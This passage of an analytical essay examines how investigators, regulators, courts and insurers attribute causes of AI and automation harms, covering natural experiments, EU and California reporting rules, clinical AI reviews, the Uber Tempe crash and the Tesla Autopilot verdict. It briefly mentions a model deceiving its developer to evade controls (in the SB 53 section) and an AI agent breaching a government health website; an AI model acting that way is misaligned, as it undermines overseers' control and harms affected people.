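### Staggered releases, regional differences and withdrawals

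Companies often release a new version in some places before others, which can create a natural experiment. Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot in one group of countries in March and in another in June. Between February and April, harmful incidents rise from 20 to 32 per million uses in the first group and from 18 to 22 in the second. Investigators can subtract the second group's increase from the first's, as Ellison and colleagues did with interest rates, and attribute the remaining 8 incidents per million uses to the new version.

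This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The estimate would be wrong if the company had chosen the first group because its users were more experienced, and their use of the product was changing differently. It also takes a lot of data. With a million uses per group per month, the estimate of 8 has a standard error of about 9.6. Reducing the standard error to half the estimate would take about 6 million uses per group per month.

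Regional differences can help in the same way. If a law makes a company add a safeguard in one country, the company did not choose that country because its harm rate was high or low. This resembles Bernanke's argument that politics largely determined when countries left the gold standard. It also has the same weakness, because legislators may have responded to earlier harm.

A sudden withdrawal has that weakness more often, because companies tend to withdraw systems after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably be better anyway. The self-driving car company Cruise stopped operating in California after a serious incident in October 2023. Abraham and colleagues thought that Cruise's suspension probably explained a shift in the state's collision records, although their method dated the shift to August, two months earlier. A drop in collisions after a fleet leaves the road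 also doesn't show whether the remaining cars are safer.

The same study compares the number of deepfake incidents (involving fake images, video or audio made with AI) before and after policies against them. After TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database fell by 1.78 standard deviations, adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools. Later government measures, including the EU AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement, had no measurable effect or were followed by increases. Abraham and colleagues concluded that policies work when they reach a platform that can enforce them, but not when they have to reach anonymous users around the world.

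That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The database recorded very few deepfake incidents before 2023, so a few missing reports could look like a large improvement. The count also covers all platforms, but TikTok's policy applied only to TikTok. Government measures came after powerful deepfake tools had spread, when incidents might have risen under any policy. A stronger study would compare TikTok with similar platforms that kept their old rules, as economists compared countries that left the gold standard with those that stayed on it.

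### What reporting laws require on causes

Mandatory reports could reduce the selection problem. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires them for serious incidents. Its definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, including the words "directly or indirectly". But harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. Under Article 73, reports are due within 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

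A draft reporting template from the European Commission includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" It leaves definitive root causes to a final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions like these may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report deaths or injuries that result from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or from loss of control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert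 an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Under both definitions, someone must judge whether an AI system led to a harm, but not how much of the harm it caused. The reports may also be of little use to outside researchers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, EU reports go to different authorities that have no duty to combine or publish them, and SB 53 does not require public disclosure. Both laws also leave out most minor failures and near misses.

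In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident reporting in force. New York's RAISE Act, which uses California's definition, is due to take effect in January 2027. In November 2026, the OECD monitor recorded that Australia's prime minister had announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reports. The announcement followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health website in June.

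### Reviewing clinical failures in the same way

Hospitals may be a good place to start collecting comparable cases. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review deaths and complications to learn from them without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar reviews for harms and near misses that involve clinical AI.

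A clinician would first record the tool, the user's role, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been, and the actual or potential harm. Investigators would then add technical details such as the model version and logs, if they could get them. Finally, a panel would classify the case by its trigger, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care, and the corrective action.

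In one example, a new patient's records list the arthritis drug methotrexate without saying how often to take it. Her pill bottle is labeled for daily use, a dangerous error because patients with her condition take the drug weekly. The AI tool recommends a refill with daily dosing. The trigger is the incomplete record and the wrong label, and the mechanism is that the tool accepts the label as correct. The effect on care is an unsafe recommendation, and the corrective actions include an automatic check of the dosing frequency.

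If many hospitals filled in the same fields on the incident form, researchers could find cases with the same trigger and compare hospitals that had the automatic check with those that did not. They would still need to know how often each hospital's tool handled such prescriptions safely, which the proposed form does not record. Hospitals might be able to get that number from the tool's logs.

The proposal is untested in practice. Mui and colleagues produced their five examples by giving prepared cases to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Short prepared cases are also easier to classify than real ones. Reviews would miss failures in which no clinician suspected the AI tool, and vendors may update a tool before anyone can reproduce the problem.

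### Whether current data could support a comparison like Bernanke's

An AI version of the gold-standard regression might look like this:

log(expected incidentsᵢₜ) = log(usesᵢₜ) + aᵢ + dₜ + β × CHECKᵢₜ

Here i is a product and t is a month. The term aᵢ allows for lasting differences between products, and dₜ for anything that affects all of them in the same month, such as a wave of press attention. CHECK is 1 if the product had an output check that month and 0 otherwise. The check multiplies the harm rate by e^β, so if e^β were 0.5, the check would halve the rate.

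Researchers could not estimate this equation from the public databases, which cover an unknown share of incidents and seldom record which safeguards a product had. Mengesha and colleagues point out that, for most kinds of harm, figures on use do not exist or are not public.

California's records of self-driving cars come closest to allowing such a comparison, because they include both collisions and miles driven. When Abraham and colleagues divided the AI Incident Database's count by the mileage, the rate appeared to fall between December 2020 and November 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. A few companies drive most of the miles, so even complete records would contain few independent cases. Researchers would also need to know when and how each company changed its software.

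AI companies are in a much better position because they know which version each user had, when it changed and how many people used it, and they can sample conversations that went well. For common failures, a company could run this regression on its own data, with regions or groups of customers in place of products. Several companies could pool their results if they agreed on what to count as harm. None of this would help much with rare disasters, because there would be too few cases to compare, however good the records were.

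## Organisational causes, and how investigators and courts divide responsibility

An organisation's role in an AI failure is harder to test than that of a prompt or a model, because a company cannot rerun a launch meeting with a different person in charge, and few organisations are similar enough to compare. Investigators therefore face much the same difficulty as historians of the Federal Reserve.

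### The death of Benjamin Strong

Congress had designed the Federal Reserve as a decentralised system, and in the 1920s it relied largely on Benjamin Strong's skill and personality to hold it together. In 1928, as tuberculosis weakened him, the system began to tighten money to restrain the stock market, despite his serious reservations. He died that October. His successor at the New York Fed, George Harrison, could not stop the Board in Washington and the regional reserve banks from claiming more power. Harrison and the Board then quarrelled until 1929 over whether to limit loans to stockbrokers by persuasion or by raising interest rates.

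Friedman and Schwartz's claim that Strong would have avoided many of the later mistakes led other scholars to examine closely what he had believed. But even a complete record of his beliefs in 1928 could not show how he would have responded to the crisis of 1931, which came after his death.

Bernanke thought this debate "somewhat misses the point". Whatever Strong would have done, his death left the world's most important central bank essentially leaderless and short of expertise. The bank then made decisions that better leadership or a more centralised structure might well have prevented. Bernanke counted the death as another natural experiment, and it has the main feature of one, since Strong's tuberculosis was unrelated to the state of the economy.

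Bernanke's reply still depends on a counterfactual, but one that is easier to investigate. Historians can examine whether a better-run central bank copes better with panics by studying other central banks, or the two reserve banks that followed different policies in Mississippi, whereas only Strong's papers bear on what he personally would have done. His death is weak evidence by itself, because it is a single case and the tightening had begun months earlier.

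Changing the question in the same way helps with AI companies. When OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, nobody could know what a more cautious executive would have decided. Investigators could still ask whether testers had the power to delay a release, and whether companies that give them that power release fewer faulty models.

### Where to stop tracing causes

Even investigators who know exactly what an organisation did have to decide how far back to look for causes. In the earlier hospital example, the physician accepted the software's wrong suggestion partly because the hospital had cut staff training. The hospital may have cut training because its budget shrank, which would have had causes of its own.

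The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) that no objective rule determines where the search for an accident's causes should end. In practice, people stop when they run out of information, when they reach something familiar enough to accept as an explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix. Where they stop also depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to assign responsibility stops at a person who made a mistake while in control of their own actions, whereas someone who wants to prevent a repetition continues until they find something to change.

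Two competent investigators can therefore agree on every event and still name different causes, as experts often did when they read the same failed agent runs. Professional investigators are also trained to start from different assumptions. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals and concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the manual's assumptions about how accidents happen. They did not give several teams the same accident to investigate, so their study cannot show how much the teams' conclusions would have differed.

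Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks investigators should stop looking for a root cause. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators set limits for companies, managers set limits for staff, and staff and software set limits for machines, while information about what is happening is supposed to flow back up. An accident means these controls failed to keep the system within safe limits.

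An investigator using her method first identifies the hazard and the limits that should have contained it, then works out who was responsible for enforcing each limit. For each person or organisation, the investigator asks what they did, what they knew, and why their actions seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, the investigator looks for weaknesses that affected several of them, such as poor communication or pressure to meet a deadline. In the hospital, the investigator would start from "the physician made an error" and ask why the software presented a doubtful suggestion with no warning, and how the hospital's managers would have learned that staff had stopped questioning it.

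This method usually identifies more things to fix than a search for one culprit does, but it doesn't entirely avoid Rasmussen's problem, because somebody still has to decide whether the map ends at the hospital, the software company or the legislature. It also doesn't rank the repairs it recommends, and a hospital that can afford only two of twelve needs to know which two would prevent the most harm.

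There is also a good case for naming someone responsible. An injured patient needs somebody to pay for treatment, and nobody can collect money from "the system". If everyone shares responsibility in some unspecified way, nobody has much reason to spend money on prevention. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A court can apply that rule by comparing what prevention would have cost each party, without working out how much of the harm each cause produced.

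Leveson answers that blame makes people hide what investigators need to know. McGregor gave a similar reason why companies are reluctant to share records of AI incidents. American transport safety partly avoids this conflict by having different institutions investigate accidents and assign blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and, in its own words, issues recommendations "aimed at preventing future accidents". Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's conclusions about the cause as evidence.

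### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB distinguished one probable cause from several contributing factors.

| Status | Who | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The operator | Failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone |
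| Contributing | Uber | Inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks |
| Contributing | Uber | Ineffective oversight of operators |
| Contributing | Uber | Too little done about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually does the job |
| Contributing | The pedestrian | Crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired |
| Contributing | Arizona's transport department | Insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing |

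The NTSB attributed all three of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. It did not assign percentages of responsibility, and the label "probable cause" does not mean that the operator's share was the largest. Either an attentive operator or a car that braked for pedestrians might have prevented the death. According to the Daily Herald, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, and Uber's system could not brake automatically in an emergency. The company relied on the operator to brake.

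A critic on the website Visual Expert objects to how the NTSB divided responsibility. Research shows that people who monitor a highly automated vehicle become less vigilant and slower to react, even in fairly short sessions. The NTSB accepted this, so the critic was surprised that the agency still named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failure to plan for it as only a contributing factor. The objection is strong if the purpose is prevention, because Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop watching. It is weaker as a defence of this operator, who was streaming a television show, because the research shows that attention fades during monitoring but doesn't show that operators are unable to avoid watching television.

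Some of the findings are also easier to test than others. Engineers could feed the car's recorded sensor data to software with emergency braking switched on and estimate whether the car would have stopped. Nobody can rerun the operator's drive without the phone, though an alert driver's reaction time is well known. It is much harder to say whether a better safety culture would have saved the pedestrian, because that could have meant a second person in the car, stricter supervision, emergency braking switched on, or no test on that road at all. An investigator has to choose one of these before answering.

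Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Criminal courts look for an identifiable person who broke a law, which is close to Rasmussen's description of where people stop tracing causes when they want to assign responsibility.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Investigators published their findings on the Tempe crash, but outsiders know far less about an American strike in 2026 that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. The US military was choosing targets with the help of Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to old intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir denies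 that there is evidence against its software, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

The three explanations in the press reports could all be true. Old intelligence could have put the school on a target list, a warning could have led to its removal, and a careful human check could have caught the error even after the warning failed. Palantir's software might also have worked as designed and still have contributed, if its speed left people too little time to check. To find out, investigators would need to know what data the system received, what it recommended, and how long anyone spent reviewing the recommendation. They could then give analysts the same old data without the software and see whether they chose the same target, but only the military has the records for such a test.

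### The case against Tesla

A civil court has to decide whether somebody pays, even when the evidence is imperfect. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, in use. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Benavides's estate and Angulo settled separately with McGee, then sued Tesla.

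In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) let the main claim go to a jury. The plaintiffs had to show that a defect in the car was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in causing the injuries, but not that it was the only or main cause. McGee's admission that he had driven carelessly therefore did not clear Tesla.

This standard requires less precise evidence than a scientist might want. In the earlier example of the deleted files, the chance that another model would not have deleted them was between 69 and 94 percent. A court would not need a narrower estimate, because the whole range is above 50 percent. If the chance were 49 percent, however, the claim would fail completely.

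The plaintiffs' experts blamed several features of the car. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee would have crashed anyway.

| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for | Without it there, McGee would probably have paid more attention | He knew the road and its stop sign well, and chose to drive dangerously |
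| The car checked for hands on the wheel instead of watching the driver's face | A camera would have noticed his inattention sooner | He was steering for the last 20 seconds, and nobody can show that a camera would have made him look up |
| The car did not brake or warn him | It had detected the stop sign, the SUV and Angulo in time | The detecting software was only collecting data and could not control the car, which McGee was accelerating |

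Tesla's strongest point is its evidence that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped by itself in those conditions. That is a good reply to the argument about braking, but it does not answer the argument that Autopilot made McGee careless. In a car without Autopilot, he might have kept his eyes on the road. McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to act as a "copilot" and avoid obstacles.

The evidence that Autopilot changed McGee's behaviour was weaker than the evidence about braking. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that no study showed Tesla drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. She also accepted that it was speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Comparing many drivers could measure Autopilot's average effect on attention, but it would not show what McGee would have done that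 night.

Cummings could not separate the car's systems either, because Autopilot, the collision warning and the automatic brakes depended on each other in ways that outsiders could not see. So she was unwilling to say that Autopilot alone, or a particular combination of failures, had caused the crash. The court did not require her to, because the plaintiffs were suing one company for the whole car.

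The court's test for re-enactments resembles the conditions for a fair replay of an AI agent. A re-enactment has to match the accident in the respects that matter to the question, but it need not be identical. Tesla's expert had driven three other 2019 cars toward targets to show that they would not have avoided the crash. Judge Beth Bloom excluded the first set of tests, in which cars approached a target from behind, in their own lane, in daylight and at 25 miles per hour. McGee's car had hit the side of a vehicle off the road, at night and nearly 40 miles per hour faster.

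### What the jury's percentages measure

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. According to Benson & Bingham's *Would Recent Multi-million Dollar Verdict Against Tesla Happen in Nevada*, the jury set the victims' total compensation at $129 million, which makes Tesla's share about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and which Tesla alone has to pay.

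These figures are percentages of fault under the statute, which is reproduced in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026). They do not measure how much of the crash each party caused. If either careful driving or a better car would have prevented the crash, the driving and the car were each necessary for the whole crash, and each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's formula. The jury could still reasonably find that a man groping for his phone at 62 miles per hour had behaved worse than the company that sold him the car. It did not have to say how much of the 33 percent came from each alleged defect, and another jury with the same evidence might have chosen 20 percent or 50.

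The percentages also depend on whom the jury can consider. McGee was not a defendant at the trial. Under the Florida statute, a jury can assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit only if the defendant raises that person's fault in time and proves it. If Tesla had failed to do so, it would have owed the whole $129 million for the same crash. In 2011 Florida's legislature also overruled a court decision that had kept the driver's fault out of some cases in which a defective car made injuries worse. The legislature made a judgment about fairness when it declared that fault "should be apportioned among all responsible persons".

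Under the law in most American states, the same 67–33 split would leave a driver who was 67 percent at fault with no payment from Tesla for their own injuries. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. Florida's current statute bars payment to anyone more than half to blame for their own injuries. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so this rule did not affect them.

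The jury's division of blame could also affect the punitive damages. Tesla argued that Florida limits them to three times the compensation it actually owes, which is $42.6 million. That would cap them at about $128 million and cut the award by $72 million. A cap based on the full $129 million in compensation would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in early 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and on 9 July Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own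 brief that day, lists the appeal as pending.

That document, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), argues against using such verdicts as a deterrent. The Chamber and three other industry groups argue that the judgment punishes Tesla for adding a safety feature, since the jury could not have found a defect in Autopilot if the car didn't have it. They warn that companies might then leave out features that save lives. They add that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily and might be hit from behind.

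This is a reasonable worry, but it depends on facts that the trial was not designed to establish. A jury hears about one crash, and the drivers whom Autopilot may have saved do not appear in court. If Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes, liability that drives it off the market would lead to more deaths. But if camera monitoring would have prevented crashes like McGee's and kept Autopilot's benefits, liability gives companies a reason to install cameras.

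### Presumptions in European law

The plaintiffs in Florida needed experts, access to the car's data and six years. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes such claims easier to prove. It covers products, including software such as AI systems, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It applies to death, injury, property damage and loss of data, so a chatbot's flattery would fall under it only if it led to one of these harms, such as a medically recognised psychological injury.

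An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But Article 10 lets a court presume some of this:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the claimant has shown that the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
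- The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a kitchen burns down with a home robot in it, and the owner shows that the model controlling the robot often misjudges heat. Fire is a typical result of that defect, so the court presumes that the defect caused this fire. The company could then rebut the presumption with logs showing that the robot was switched off at the time.

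A presumption determines who loses when nobody can tell what happened. The directive usually places that risk on the company, which has the logs, the old versions and the engineers. The disadvantage is that a company may have to pay for harm its product did not cause if its records are too poor to prove otherwise. That gives companies a reason to keep better records, which investigators also need.

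The directive also treats shared causes differently from Florida's statute. If a defect and a third party's carelessness together cause the damage, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation, although national law may let it recover part of that from the third party. The victim's own fault can still reduce the payment. The table applies these rules to a crash like McGee's, in which the driver is 67 percent at fault and the manufacturer 33 percent.

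| Who sues, and under which rule | Share of the compensation the manufacturer owes |
|---|---|
| Bystanders, Florida, driver's fault proved | 33% |
| Bystanders, Florida, driver's fault not raised | 100% |
| The driver, Florida's present statute | 0% |
| Bystanders, EU directive | 100% |

The facts of the crash are the same in all four rows. European courts can compensate the bystanders without first deciding how much of the crash to attribute to the car, because that question matters only later, between the manufacturer and the driver.

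### What insurers need to know

Companies that face such claims want insurance, and insurers have their own reasons to investigate. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim involving an AI agent. They also recommend that insurers arrange for technical investigators in advance, use standard reporting forms and record what they learn in a shared database. Several of them work for insurers or for a company set up to underwrite AI, so they have a commercial interest in this market, but they also know what a claims department asks for.

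An insurer has to decide whether the policy covers the cause of a loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude some losses for now, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model, because more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three suppliers. One bad update could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer with such an exclusion has to know whether a loss came from the model or from the way the customer used it, and in the two-fault example most of the harm came from both. More investigation would not settle that claim, so the policy has to state in advance what happens when an excluded cause and a covered one combine. Some property policies already do this by excluding any loss to which the excluded cause contributed.

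Insurers also have to decide whether many losses are one event. Suppose a faulty agent costs each of 40 customers $50,000, and the policy pays losses above $100,000 per event, up to $1 million. If each customer's loss is a separate event, none reaches $100,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If the shared fault makes them a single event, the loss is $2 million and the insurer pays the full $1 million. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to specify in the contract what links losses into one event. The link could be the same model version, attack or week, and an investigator can then look for it.

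To set a price, an insurer needs to know how much an output check lowers the average customer's losses, not what share of a past loss to attribute to a missing check. Trout and colleagues propose basing premiums on a system's design and safeguards, and using test results in place of claims data, which go out of date quickly when models change every few months. They are encouraged by the Closed Claims Project, which pooled American medical malpractice claims and turned them into advice. They credit that advice with helping to reduce deaths sharply.

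Insurance claims, like incident reports, cover only cases where something went wrong, but an insurer also knows which customers never made a claim. If its application forms record each customer's safeguards, it can compare loss rates between customers with an output check and those without. Customers who install checks may also be more careful in other ways, so the comparison would probably exaggerate the check's effect unless the insurer allowed for that.
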